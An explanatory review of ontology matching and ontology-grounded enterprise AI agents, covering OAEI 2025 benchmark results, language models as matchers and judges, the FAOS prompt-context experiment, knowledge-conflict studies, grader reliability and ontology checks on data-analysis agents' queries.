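In the anatomy track, programs match 2,744 categories of mouse anatomy with 3,304 of human anatomy. People compiled the reference list of about 1,500 correspondences by hand. A program that only looks for identical names finds 62 per cent of them and is almost never wrong, so a high score partly reflects how many names the two ontologies share.

The conference track uses seven smaller ontologies about organising academic conferences, with categories such as Paper, Reviewer and Session Chair. Matching every pair gives 21 tasks. People also compiled this track's reference list by hand, then extended it and corrected correspondences that had unwanted logical consequences. Looking for identical names finds only 41 per cent of the correspondences in the list.

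For the biomedical track, the organisers took the answers from Mondo, which brings together disease concepts from around the world, and the Unified Medical Language System, which links many medical vocabularies. A program scores well if it agrees with the links already in those two resources. The five tasks cover diseases, tumours, body parts and drugs, and each ontology has thousands of categories.

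The complex-matching track covers correspondences in which one category equals a combination of others. Experts agreed on the reference list for its conference ontologies.

### Language models against older systems

LogMap, an older system, compares names and structure and uses logic to remove contradictions. LogMapLLM adds a language model to judge only LogMap's uncertain correspondences. Matcha uses language models alongside other methods. Agent-OM relies on language models the most, using language-model agents to run the matching process. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes two versions, one with commercial models for the best results and a cheaper one with open models.

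The table shows F-measures from 2025. The circular-economy track uses ontologies about reusing materials and products, and the archaeology track uses vocabularies in English, French, German and Italian.

| System | Anatomy | Conference | Biomedical (average) | Circular economy | Archaeology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogMap | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.90 | – | 0.75 | – | – |
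| Matcha | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Agent-OM | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Identical names only | 0.77 | 0.53 | – | – | – |

Language models had no general advantage. Agent-OM did well on anatomy and was the only system to find any correct French–Italian matches, but it scored only 0.21 on tumours. Its biomedical average covers four of the five tasks, on which LogMap averaged 0.73. LogMap-Bio, a version of LogMap that consults other biomedical ontologies instead of a language model, had the best biomedical average, 0.76. ALIN led the conference track with 0.65, only 0.12 above the program that looks for identical names.

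The organisers write that existing methods have reached a plateau on the tracks that match categories. They also found that confidence scores can mislead. On the circular-economy track, the matches to which Matcha gave its highest confidence score were all wrong. All four systems on that track wrongly matched categories whose names merely shared a word.

OAEI (2026) scheduled the next campaign's results for 30 September and its workshop for late October. The 2025 figures come from models that are now at least one generation old, so they are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

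### From candidates to correspondences

One of the biomedical tasks is to match NCIT, a cancer thesaurus, with the Disease Ontology. Asking a language model about every possible pair would take about 136 million questions, so most systems first search for likely candidates and ask the model only about those. *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (Taboada, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, MILA, and shows how it handles one kind of tumour.

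1. **Indexing.** MILA turns every name and synonym in both ontologies into a vector, so that similar names have similar vectors.
2. **Retrieval.** For each name of a category, it finds up to five similar names in the other ontology and ranks the categories they belong to. For NCIT's "clear cell sarcoma of soft tissue", the top candidate is "kidney clear cell sarcoma", with a similarity of 0.956. This is the wrong tumour. It ranks first because NCIT also lists the synonym "clear cell sarcoma – not kidney", which closely resembles "childhood kidney clear cell sarcoma" apart from the word "not".
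3. **Shortcut.** If two categories are each other's top candidate, MILA accepts the match without consulting the language model. It matches "autoimmune nervous system disorder" to "autoimmune disease of the nervous system" this way. The sarcoma and the kidney tumour do not qualify.
4. **Judgement.** MILA asks the model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, whether the two categories are equivalent. The model rejects the kidney tumour and accepts the next candidate, "clear cell sarcoma". MILA then stops, after two questions instead of the five that a simpler system would have asked.
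5. **Filtering.** Many systems end by removing correspondences with low confidence or those that lead to contradictions. MILA skips this step.

Taboada and colleagues compared MILA with published results from earlier contests. MILA had the highest F-measure on four of the five biomedical tasks when no system could train on sample answers. So Agent-OM's weak results on biomedical tasks do not show that language models are unsuited to them.

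MILA's prompt contains only the names of the two ontologies and the main names of the two categories. This can work in medicine, where many names have a standard meaning that appears in the model's training data. With Customer and Client, the model would have only two ordinary words to compare and might well call them equivalent, even if one company counts only accounts that have paid in the last 90 days. The prompt would omit that definition, as in the contract questions, even though the ontology might include it a few lines below the name.

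Other systems give the model more information. KROMA (Nguyen, Barcelos and colleagues, 2025) looks up definitions, synonyms and examples in outside sources and adds them to the prompt. It also checks whether the broader and narrower categories around the two candidates match, and sends uncertain pairs to a human expert. Nguyen and colleagues report that the extra knowledge improved accuracy by 6.65 per cent and the structural check improved it by 2.68 per cent.

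### Plausible matches that contradict one another

Each correspondence can look reasonable while the whole set is impossible. Suppose the invented company's ontology has the rule that no Prospect is a Customer. In the ontology of the company it has bought, a Trial User is a kind of Client. A matching program proposes two correspondences:

Prospect = Trial User

Customer = Client

Together with the rule about trial users, these imply that every prospect is a customer. The first ontology forbids that, so Prospect can have no members. Logicians call such a category unsatisfiable. Software that enforces the logic would reject any real prospect someone entered.

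A person who reviewed the two correspondences separately might approve both. The contradiction appears only when software combines them with the rules in both ontologies. Programs that do this can then repair the set by deleting a correspondence or weakening one. Here, replacing "Customer = Client" with "every Customer is a Client" would be enough, because a trial user could then be a client without being a customer. Deleting "Prospect = Trial User" would also work. Logic cannot determine which repair fits the business, so someone who knows what the second company meant by "client" has to choose. (Researchers have also built agents that repair correspondences by talking to each other.)

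On the conference track, OAEI (2025) merged each pair of ontologies using each system's correspondences and checked for contradictions.

| System | F-measure | Tasks with a contradiction, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| ALIN | 0.65 | 7 |
| LogMap | 0.64 | 0 |
| Matcha | 0.63 | 9 |
| Agent-OM | 0.61 | 8 |
| LSMatch | 0.55 | 0 |

The F-measure does not reflect these contradictions. ALIN and LogMap have almost the same score, but software could load all of LogMap's results without creating an unsatisfiable category, and only two-thirds of ALIN's. Results without contradictions are not necessarily accurate, however. LSMatch finds few correspondences, so they have fewer chances to conflict.

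OAEI also counts a milder problem, in which merging two ontologies creates a new relation inside one of them. In one pair, several systems' correspondences implied that every invited speaker is the author of a paper. This contradicts no rule, but an agent that emails authors about their manuscripts would write to speakers who never submitted one. Some of these new relations may be true but missing from the original ontology, so a program cannot safely delete them all.

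A new track for 2026, covering defence, intelligence and security, makes the effect of logical repairs easier to study. OAEI (2026) provides the track's expert-checked reference lists both with and without these repairs.

### Language models as judges of doubtful cases

LogMap marks some of its correspondences as uncertain and can pass them to an outside judge. Human experts are expensive, so Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, used language models instead. They tested several small, cheap models on nine anatomy and biomedical tasks. A typical question was whether "alveolus epithelium", described as a kind of lung epithelium, meant the same thing as "Alveolar_Epithelium", described as a kind of epithelium.

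The best combination was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that included synonyms. On average, it accepted 82 per cent of the correct correspondences and rejected 73 per cent of the wrong ones. Deciding the same cases on its own, LogMap accepted 85 per cent of the correct ones but rejected only 24 per cent of the wrong ones. The results varied by subject. In one tumour task, the model accepted about 591 of 704 correct correspondences but also about 245 of 601 wrong ones.

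The effect on the complete lists of correspondences was smaller, because LogMap had already assigned high confidence to most of them. Average precision rose from 0.81 to 0.85, recall fell slightly, and the F-measure rose from 0.737 to 0.749. This improvement moved LogMap from fifth to second place overall on the 2025 biomedical track. The experiments cost less than $50 in total.

Lushnei and colleagues also replaced the model with simulated experts who made random errors at a fixed rate. The language model was about as useful as a simulated expert who is wrong 20 per cent of the time. No real experts took part, so the study does not show how the model compares with a doctor or an anatomist.

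Whether such a judge helps depends on which correspondences the matching program sends it. In OAEI's tests with simulated experts, ALIN's F-measure on the conference ontologies was 0.67 without help and 0.79 with a perfect expert, but 0.64 with an expert who was wrong 20 per cent of the time. Most of the correspondences ALIN submitted were wrong, so the expert's errors produced many false approvals, and only 36 per cent of its "yes" answers were correct. LogMap submitted fewer than half as many correspondences, and its score barely fell with the same expert.

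Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, since most OAEI reference lists are public. When Lushnei and colleagues gave a model the identification codes of two categories without their names, it did no better than chance. The model had probably not memorised the list of codes, but its training data could still have included pages that link the same diseases by name.

### What kinds of mistake the models make

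Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran ten language models inside Agent-OM on seven OAEI tracks and collected their errors in *OAEI-LLM-T*. They sorted the differences between the models' matches and the reference lists into six types. In their examples, the correct match for Chair is Chairman.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing from the model's list | The model finds no match for Chair |
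| Missing from the reference list | The model matches two categories that the reference leaves unmatched |
| Too broad | Chair = Conference Role |
| Too narrow | Chair = Session Chair |
| False | Chair = Conference Furniture |
| Disputed | Chair = Conference Chair |

On the anatomy track, the GPT, Claude and Qwen models more often left out correspondences, while Gemma and ChatGLM more often added extra ones. When a model matched a category to the wrong partner, most of the errors were disputed or too narrow, and very few were plainly false. Of the kinds of mismatch described for the billing agent, the models seldom confused two different meanings but often chose the wrong level of detail. Errors of detail can be harder for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer would quickly notice a conference chair matched to furniture, but might approve a match to Session Chair.

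The proportions depend on GPT-4o, which sorted the wrong matches into types and was one of the ten models under test. Its instructions defined a disputed match as one whose label is "relevant" to the correct label. This definition covers many matches that no expert would defend, so the count of disputed matches probably overstates how often the reference lists are questionable.

Some errors may also have come from Agent-OM's search rather than the model's judgement. Qiang and colleagues point out that the system can miss a correspondence because the search never retrieved the right candidate. An engineer could separate the two causes by giving the model the correct pair directly.

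### When no single category matches

One ontology may have a category Accepted Paper, while another has only Paper and a record of each decision. The correct correspondence then combines several terms:

Accepted Paper = Paper with the decision Acceptance

The invented company's 90-day rule for active customers has the same form, because it combines accounts with their payments. If the other company's ontology has the categories Account, Open Account and Payment but none for active customers, a program that matches each category to only one other may choose Open Account, which is plausible but wrong.

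Software still handles such combinations poorly. In 2025 Matcha was the only system to enter the hand-checked conference part of the complex track, and none of the combinations it proposed was correct. Some broke the required format by joining a category directly to a property. Matcha did better on a newer measure that gives credit for partial similarity, with F-measures between 0.40 and 0.59 on the conference pairs. But that measure also counts simple one-to-one matches, and OAEI suggests that Matcha's many simple matches may explain its lead.

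Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2025), in *Complex Ontology Matching with Large Language Model Embeddings*, had more success by starting from a user's question, such as "Which are the accepted papers?" Their program runs the question on the first database, finds some of the same papers in the second, and looks for a description there that fits them. It compares vectors from language models, whereas the earlier version compared words by spelling and could confuse "Review" with "Reviewer".

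Sousa and colleagues scored the results by comparing sets of records, as in the billing example. In the most precise version, 39 per cent of the correspondences selected exactly the same records on both sides, up from 21 per cent. People had to write 100 questions for the test, and the method needs records that appear in both databases. A company may share some customers with a competitor it has bought, but it would share few with a supplier.

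Two categories can also overlap without any simple combination making them equal. A track that started in 2025 tests this with schemes that companies use to classify products. In the reference list for two of them, GPC and UNSPSC, only 255 of 19,620 relations are equalities, and 17,738 are partial overlaps. The best F-measure on this pair was 0.6 per cent. For another pair, ETIM and eClass, where about two-thirds of the relations are equalities, the best score was 44 per cent. The organisers also tried a more forgiving measure, which compares all the subcategories under each category and gives credit for partial overlap, but the best result on GPC and UNSPSC was still only 9 per cent.

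These scores matter more to many companies than the anatomy scores, because product schemes often divide the same goods in different ways. If a supplier's category mixes hand tools with power tools, an agent that treats it as equivalent to the company's Power Tools category could apply a power-tool discount to hammers.

### How far people agree

Michelle Cheatham and Pascal Hitzler published a different version of the conference reference list in 2014. They asked a group of people whether they agreed with each correspondence on the original list, then set that correspondence's confidence to the share who agreed. According to OAEI, some correspondences fell from full confidence to nearly zero.

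The 2025 results suggest that about a fifth of the official correspondences lacked the support of at least half the group. OAEI scores each system against the original list and again after removing every correspondence that fewer than half the group accepted. LSMatch's precision was 0.88 both times, so it had the same number of right answers, but its recall rose from 0.42 to 0.53. The shorter list must therefore be about 79 per cent (0.42 / 0.53) as long as the original. The scores of the four other systems that give all their correspondences full confidence yield almost the same figure.

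The choice of list also affects how the systems compare. The seven systems' F-measures ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 on the original list, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 on the shorter one. A lead of one or two points on the conference track, like ALIN's over LogMap, is therefore weak evidence that one system is better.

OAEI describes the group as a crowd, so some of the disagreement may reflect a lack of experience with organising conferences. The group also judged only correspondences already on the list, so it could remove doubtful ones but not add any that the original compilers had missed. A program that found a missing correspondence would still be penalised for it.

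### From a list of correspondences to an agent's request

The contests compare two written ontologies, but a model's learned concepts are not written down. The contests come closest to testing these concepts when a language model judges whether two names mean the same thing. But a model can correctly match Customer to Client and still select the wrong accounts, because matching the names doesn't require it to identify which accounts either one covers.

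The scores are more directly useful when an agent has to work across two ontologies. Suppose a manager asks it to refund the delivery charge on late orders from retail clients at the newly bought company. The agent needs correspondences for client, retail, order, delivery charge and late. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all five are right is:

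0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

If 90 per cent of the correspondences in a list were correct, about four requests in ten would still contain at least one wrong correspondence. No system on the conference track reached 90 per cent.

The errors may not be independent, however. The request is fully right 90 per cent of the time if the same misunderstanding makes all five correspondences wrong together, but only 50 per cent of the time if no two errors ever occur together, and all other cases fall between these limits. Errors probably tend to cluster, because a program that misreads "order" as a purchase from a supplier is likely to mismatch delivery charges and late orders too. Logical repair can also link errors by deleting a correct correspondence that conflicts with a wrong one.

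The 90 per cent is also an average over a whole list, but a company uses some correspondences far more than others. If staff send the same kind of refund request every day, the agent uses the same five correspondences each time, and an error in one of them affects every such request rather than four in ten. The company can find that error by having someone from each business check the five before the agent issues its first refund.

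## A 1,800-run test of putting the ontology in the prompt

When an agent lacks a company's definitions, the simplest remedy is to copy them into its prompt. Tuan (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, measured how much this improves a model's answers. The experiment used FAOS (Foundation AgenticOS), a platform Tuan developed for business agents.

An ontology in FAOS has three layers. The role layer describes how people in a particular job make decisions, which figures they watch and what they can approve. The domain layer contains an industry's terms, regulations, and business measures with their healthy ranges. The interaction layer describes how work passes between roles and who has to approve it. For each request, software turns the relevant parts into text and adds at most 2,000 tokens of it to the prompt. If the text is too long, the role layer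 takes priority, followed by the domain layer.

Tuan set 50 tasks, ten for each of five industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking and Vietnamese insurance. Some were questions about terminology or regulations, and others required the model to interpret business figures or analyse a problem as someone in a given job would. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, answered every task three times under each of four conditions, for 600 runs. Repeating the experiment with Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B brought the total to 1,800.

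### Four conditions and four measures

The conditions differed in what the model received and in what happened to its answer:

- **No context.** The model saw only its basic instructions and the task.
- **Plain text.** The prompt also included eight paragraphs about the industry, about 2,000 tokens in all, taken from the documents that define the ontology.
- **Ontology.** The prompt included the three layers in their structured form.
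- **Ontology and quality judge.** The prompt was the same as in the ontology condition. A model then rated the answer and flagged weak ones for escalation, but it did not change them.

A separate grader, also Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers against keys derived from the ontology. The measure for terminology is the share of an answer's terms that match the ontology:

terminology score = |T ∩ E| / |T|

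Here T is the set of business terms in the answer and E is the set the ontology defines. The score is a form of precision, so a correct term missing from the ontology lowers it. Metric accuracy is the share of business figures that fall within the ontology's ranges, and regulatory compliance is the share of cited regulations that the ontology lists. Role consistency is the average of three ratings of how well the answer fits the job's way of making decisions, its usual figures and its style.

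The table shows Claude's mean scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Industry | No context | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
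| All tasks | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Every kind of added context raised the average in every industry. The ontology's clearest effect was on metric accuracy, where Claude's mean score rose from 0.37 to 0.74. Metric accuracy and role consistency improved significantly in all three models. Regulatory compliance improved significantly only in Qwen, and terminology did not improve significantly in any model.

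A missing definition could explain this pattern. A model may know what an underwriter does, but it can only guess the expected underwriting time in a particular platform's ontology. On that task, Claude scored 0.07 without context and 0.69 with the ontology.

### Does an ontology help most where the model knows least?

Tuan's explanation is that an ontology helps most where the model learned least in training, which the paper calls the inverse parametric knowledge effect. Parametric knowledge is what a model learned in training rather than from the prompt. Vietnamese regulations and business terms are probably rare in Claude's training data. The ontology raised Claude's scores by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, but by an average of 0.12 in the other three industries. The other two models also gained more on the Vietnamese tasks.

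The difference between the Vietnamese and English-language industries looks much smaller in the plain-text results. The eight paragraphs raised Claude's scores by 0.30 and 0.27 in the two Vietnamese industries, 0.28 in financial technology and 0.29 in healthcare, but only a little in insurance. So Claude had plenty of room to improve in two of the English-language industries, and the structured ontology helped less there than the paragraphs did.

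A low starting score also leaves more room for improvement. Vietnamese insurance started at 0.45 and could gain at most 0.55, while financial technology started at 0.66 and could gain at most 0.34. The same starting score is also used both to estimate how little the model knew and to calculate how much it gained. If the score is low by chance, the model appears more ignorant and the ontology more helpful. Tuan and Sanyal (2026) acknowledge this problem in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* when they report a similar pattern in a later experiment. A separate quiz before the main tasks would measure the model's knowledge independently of the starting score.

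Tuan also reports average gains of 0.15 for Claude, 0.22 for Qwen and 0.20 for Gemma, which would fit the idea that Claude had less to learn. But the table above gives Claude a gain of 0.19, which would almost remove the difference.

The general idea is still plausible, since a prompt cannot add information that a model already has. The experiment shows that context helps with figures and role descriptions that a model would otherwise have to guess. It gives weaker support for a rule that predicts the size of the gain from how much information the model already has.

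### Lower scores on familiar terms

Adding the ontology lowered the score on some tasks. Two of these are about standard insurance terms, the combined ratio (an insurer's claims and expenses compared with its premiums) and the persistency rate (the share of policies that customers keep). Another is about the levels of PCI-DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards. The table shows these three tasks and, for comparison, two on which the ontology helped.

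| Task | No context | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and quality judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ratio | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Persistency and lapse rates | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| PCI-DSS levels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Underwriting time | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loan approval in Vietnam | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Because the quality judge left the answers unchanged, the last two columns should differ only by chance. For PCI-DSS they differ by 0.47, so most of the apparent fall from 1.00 to 0.42 could be chance variation in three runs. The falls for the two insurance terms are more convincing because they were about 0.3 in both columns.

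Tuan suggests that the ontology takes up space in the prompt and so displaces knowledge that the model would otherwise have recalled. The paper cites work by Du and colleagues (2025), who found that longer inputs can lower a model's performance by 13.9 to 85 per cent even when they contain all the necessary information. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the plain text was also about 2,000 tokens long and it raised both insurance scores.

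The difference must come from what the two texts contained or how they presented it. The role layer takes priority in the prompt, so the structured version may have described jobs at length and left less room for insurance terms. Or the model may have repeated a short definition from the ontology and omitted details that the answer key required. Reading the prompts and answers for these two tasks would probably show the cause.

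The ontology reduced how much the meaning of the answers varied between runs in 11 of 12 combinations of model and measure. The exception was Claude's metric accuracy, where variation increased. Tuan takes this as further evidence of displacement, concluding that the ontology disrupted strong existing knowledge. But Claude scored only 0.37 on that measure without context, and the ontology doubled its score.

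### What happens when the prompt contradicts the model

Other researchers call this problem knowledge conflict, and usually study it by giving a model a document that contradicts something it learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and supplied a sentence with a wrong answer.

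When the sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99 per cent of the time. When Claude had already answered from memory and then saw the sentence, it switched 85 per cent of the time. That rate was 95 per cent for obscure subjects but only 72 per cent for well-known ones. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically, while Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always switched.

The instruction had the largest effect. All five models followed the document every time when they were told to use only that. When they were told to use their own knowledge instead, GPT-5.5 still followed the document 6 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek V3 did so 71 per cent of the time.

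An agent's designer can apply both findings by stating in the prompt that the company's definitions take precedence, and by supplying those definitions before the agent commits to another meaning. An agent that has already explained "active customer" in the ordinary sense might keep using that meaning after it retrieves the 90-day rule. Jeripity Venkata tested facts, mostly about films and books, so this would need a separate test for definitions.

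These questions were also easy in one respect, because the model could copy its answer from the sentence. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses questions that require a model to combine a supplied statement with something it already knows. For example, the model is told that heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables, then asked whether heavy rain improves his health.

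GPT-4o and GPT-5 answered at least 90 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly when the statement agreed with what they had learned. Accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent when the statement added something new, and to nearly 50 per cent, the level of guessing, when it contradicted learned knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new statements to about 90 per cent but barely raised it on contradictory ones.

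Some of the contradictory questions have doubtful answers. One is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow, given the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand. The answer is doubtful because the rain itself might harm the cacti. Still, business questions often require a model to combine a stated fact with what it already knows. If an ontology says that a company's financial year starts in July, the model has to combine that with the ordinary calendar to put a February invoice in the third quarter. A test that only covers when the financial year starts would not show whether the model can do this.

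In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) reports that supplied text influences models less when a fact changes over time or is disputed, and that these traits predict whether a model will accept a correction better than how well known the fact is. Jeripity Venkata found the opposite for stable facts, where popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not. If Augenstein's result extends to regulations, models may be less likely to accept a revised threshold when their training data contain several older ones.

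Researchers have also found that some of a model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, seem to favour either the prompt or memory. However, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two becomes slightly stronger or weaker. Adjusting a single head is therefore unlikely to make a model follow an ontology reliably.

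In the FAOS experiment, the ontology's definition of "combined ratio" may not have contradicted the one Claude had learned. A 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, which Jeripity Venkata describes, is a closer parallel. They put unrelated passages before questions that models could already answer, and the models did not use their existing knowledge in more than 60 per cent of cases. If the structured prompt contained little about insurance terms, it might have distracted Claude in the same way, while the more relevant plain text helped.

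### The grader and the answer key

The answer keys came from the ontology, which the model had never seen in the condition without context. The other conditions included extracts from it in the prompt. A large gain was therefore likely, especially for figures specific to FAOS. As in the billing example, the scores also cannot show whether the ontology is faulty.

A useful baseline would be the score for copying the supplied text. *Evaluating Sovereign Enterprise Language Models with Ontology-Guided Distillation and Contextuality Auditing* (Tuan, 2026) includes a similar baseline in a later test on 40 Vietnamese financial tasks. GPT-5 and a smaller, specially trained model each mentioned at least one expected term in 36 of the 40 answers, while copying the question would have matched at least one term in 26. Tuan warns against treating the mention of a term as correct reasoning.

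A model used as a grader may also fail to follow the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in several question sets with wrong ones and told models to grade strictly by the new key. The graders often rejected answers that matched the key because they disagreed with it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent, so newer models may largely avoid the problem, but none of the 13 models tested was a Claude model.

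This weakness matters most when an ontology defines terms differently from ordinary usage. A grader that has the same learned concept of "active customer" as the agent might approve the agent's list of 9,000 accounts and mark down a list that followed the 90-day rule.

Tuan did not have experts check the grades. He cites research in which experts and model graders agreed on only 64 to 68 per cent of specialist tasks, and estimates that such disagreement could reduce the gain in metric accuracy from 0.37 to 0.24. But random errors would shrink the measured difference between conditions, so the true gain would be larger than the measured one. A more serious problem would be a grader biased towards one condition, perhaps because answers based on the ontology share the key's wording.

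Tuan also has a commercial interest in the result, as the founder of FAOSX.AI, the company that develops the platform. The paper does report results unfavourable to the product, including the success of plain text.

None of the 50 tasks involved changing a record, so the scores do not measure misexecution. A model that can explain when a Vietnamese bank should classify a loan as non-performing might still select the wrong loans.

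### Plain text did as well as structure

In the FAOS results, Claude averaged 0.83 with plain text, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 in the two ontology conditions. Plain text and the ontology did not differ significantly on any measure, so the structured format brought no measurable advantage when the model only had to read it and answer a question. This gives some support to the argument that capable models need good documents and that building a formal ontology is wasted effort.

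But the eight paragraphs came from the ontology's own source documents. Someone had already decided which terms mattered and what they meant, then condensed the result to 2,000 tokens. The experiment therefore compares two formats for that work and doesn't measure the benefit of doing it. Ordinary company documents would contain contradictions and outdated passages. An agent would also have to find the right page first, a step that often failed in Wu and Xiao's contract experiments.

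Plain documents can also do harm. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes two studies of files that explain a software project to coding agents. In one, the files shortened the agents' running time by 28 per cent. In the other, they reduced the share of tasks the agents completed and raised costs by more than 20 per cent.

The two formats in the FAOS experiment did not contain exactly the same information either. On the question about underwriting time, Claude scored 0.69 with the ontology and 0 with plain text, probably because the text did not state the time.

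Tuan and Sanyal compared the formats again on a different task, in which models wrote test scenarios for business agents. Claude's scenarios covered 48 per cent of 125 regulatory requirements with the structured ontology, 45 per cent with plain text and 41 per cent with no context. Coverage with the ontology was not significantly higher than with either alternative. Graders rated the scenarios written with the ontology as slightly more specific to the industry, at 4.77 out of 5 against 4.62.

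The earlier experiment had found the ontology's largest gain in Vietnamese banking. In this test, Vietnamese banking scenarios written with the ontology covered 49 per cent of the requirements, compared with 57 per cent for those written with plain text and 53 per cent for those written with no context. The ontology was at a slight disadvantage, because Tuan and Sanyal withheld 30 per cent of its regulatory rules to prevent the models from copying the answers.

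*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), a later paper, describes the evidence as more favourable to ontologies. It states that plain text can compete with an ontology on terminology, but that structure has a measurable advantage in tasks about relations and roles. But Tuan's comparison on Claude found no significant advantage on any measure, including role consistency.

*Ontology-driven context engineering for semantically-aware chatbot responses*, a study under review in 2026, may offer better evidence that structure helps. It reports that chatbots gave more complete answers when they received a more detailed ontology with logical axioms. But a more detailed ontology usually contains more information, so the result could come from the added content rather than the format.

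Tuan's main reply is that ontologies do things a prompt test cannot measure. They can represent approval chains explicitly, let a company revise one role without rewriting all its documents, and provide rules that software can check. For instance, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. A model can read this rule in a paragraph, but a program needs a formal version to verify that the agent filed the report.

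That argument is sound, but the experiment does not test it. FAOS uses the ontology to prepare the model's input, and Tuan leaves checking the answers against it to future work, though researchers have tested such checks in data-analysis agents. The argument is also not a reason to put the structured version in the prompt. A company could keep the ontology for its software and generate the agent's paragraphs from it, so that a new reporting threshold would appear in both.

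## Data-analysis agents: checking queries and tool calls against the ontology

Data-analysis agents answer business questions by querying a database. They are convenient for testing the output checks that Tuan's experiment left out, because software can compare each query with the ontology before anyone relies on the answer.

### Forty-three insurance questions

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about an insurance database. They built the database from 13 of the 199 tables in an industry-standard data model and filled it with sample data. In one condition, the prompt contained the table definitions, and GPT-4 wrote a query in SQL, the usual database language. In the other, the prompt contained an ontology of the insurance business, and GPT-4 wrote a query for a knowledge graph, which presents the same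 data as linked facts like RDF triples. Software then used prewritten mappings to translate the knowledge-graph query into SQL.

| Questions | Correct with table definitions | Correct with ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, up to four tables | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| With calculations, up to four tables | 37.4% | 66.9% |
| Simple, more than four tables | 0% | 35.7% |
| With calculations, more than four tables | 0% | 38.7% |
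| All | 16.7% | 54.2% |

Some of this gain came from the people who wrote the mappings, because they had already worked out how the tables join and GPT-4 did not have to. The table definitions included no written explanation of the business, so the test does not compare an ontology with good documentation. All three researchers worked for data.world, whose platform ran the queries.

GPT-4 is also several generations old. In an October 2026 test on a protein database, Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 95.6 per cent of the questions correctly with no ontology in its prompt. The 2023 gap is therefore a poor guide to how much an ontology would help a current model.

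### Checking one query

In 2024, two of the three researchers added a check. Suppose someone asks which broker is behind each insurance claim. In the ontology, the relation "sold by" links a policy to a broker, but the model applies it to the claim:

claim – sold by – broker

Software reads the query and looks up "sold by" in the ontology. The relation's subject has to be a Policy, and a Claim is not a kind of Policy, so the query breaks a rule. The software returns an error message to the model, explaining that "sold by" applies to policies and that the query applies it to a claim. The model then rewrites the query:

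claim – made under – policy

policy – sold by – broker

Without the check, the first query would have run and returned an empty list, which a user might take to mean that no brokers were involved.

The check applies the ontology more strictly than OWL does. Given a claim with a "sold by" relation, an OWL reasoner would infer that the claim is also a policy, much as it would treat two billing contacts as one person. It would find a contradiction only if the ontology included an axiom that no claim is a policy.

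With the check and the model's repairs, accuracy on the insurance questions rose to 72 per cent. The system answered "I don't know" to another 8 per cent and was wrong on the remaining 20 per cent.

### AgentOnto: checking a plan before writing the query

*AgentOnto* (Pan, Zuo and colleagues, 2027), released in October 2026, goes further by not having the model write the query. It describes a three-part ontology that a language model builds from a company's database, documents and worked examples. The first part lists entities, such as products and regions, and their relationships. The second defines metrics, including how to calculate each one and when it applies. The third maps all of these to tables and columns. Every entry records its sources and whether a separate model call has confirmed it.

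For each request, the model drafts a plan that refers to entries in the ontology. Software checks that the plan uses only defined entities and relationships, that it follows the requirements of each metric, and that everything in it has a database mapping. If the plan passes, the software uses the mappings to compile it into a query. AgentOnto asks the user to clarify if the request leaves out something necessary, and declines if the ontology or the data cannot support the request. This approach resembles the remedy suggested earlier for overridden definitions, in which the model only names a category and software works out its members.

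Database schemas often lack the definitions that such a plan needs. Pan and colleagues counted 46 business concepts that a public set of retail questions required but the schema did not contain. They used this count to motivate the design of AgentOnto, which they evaluated on other data.

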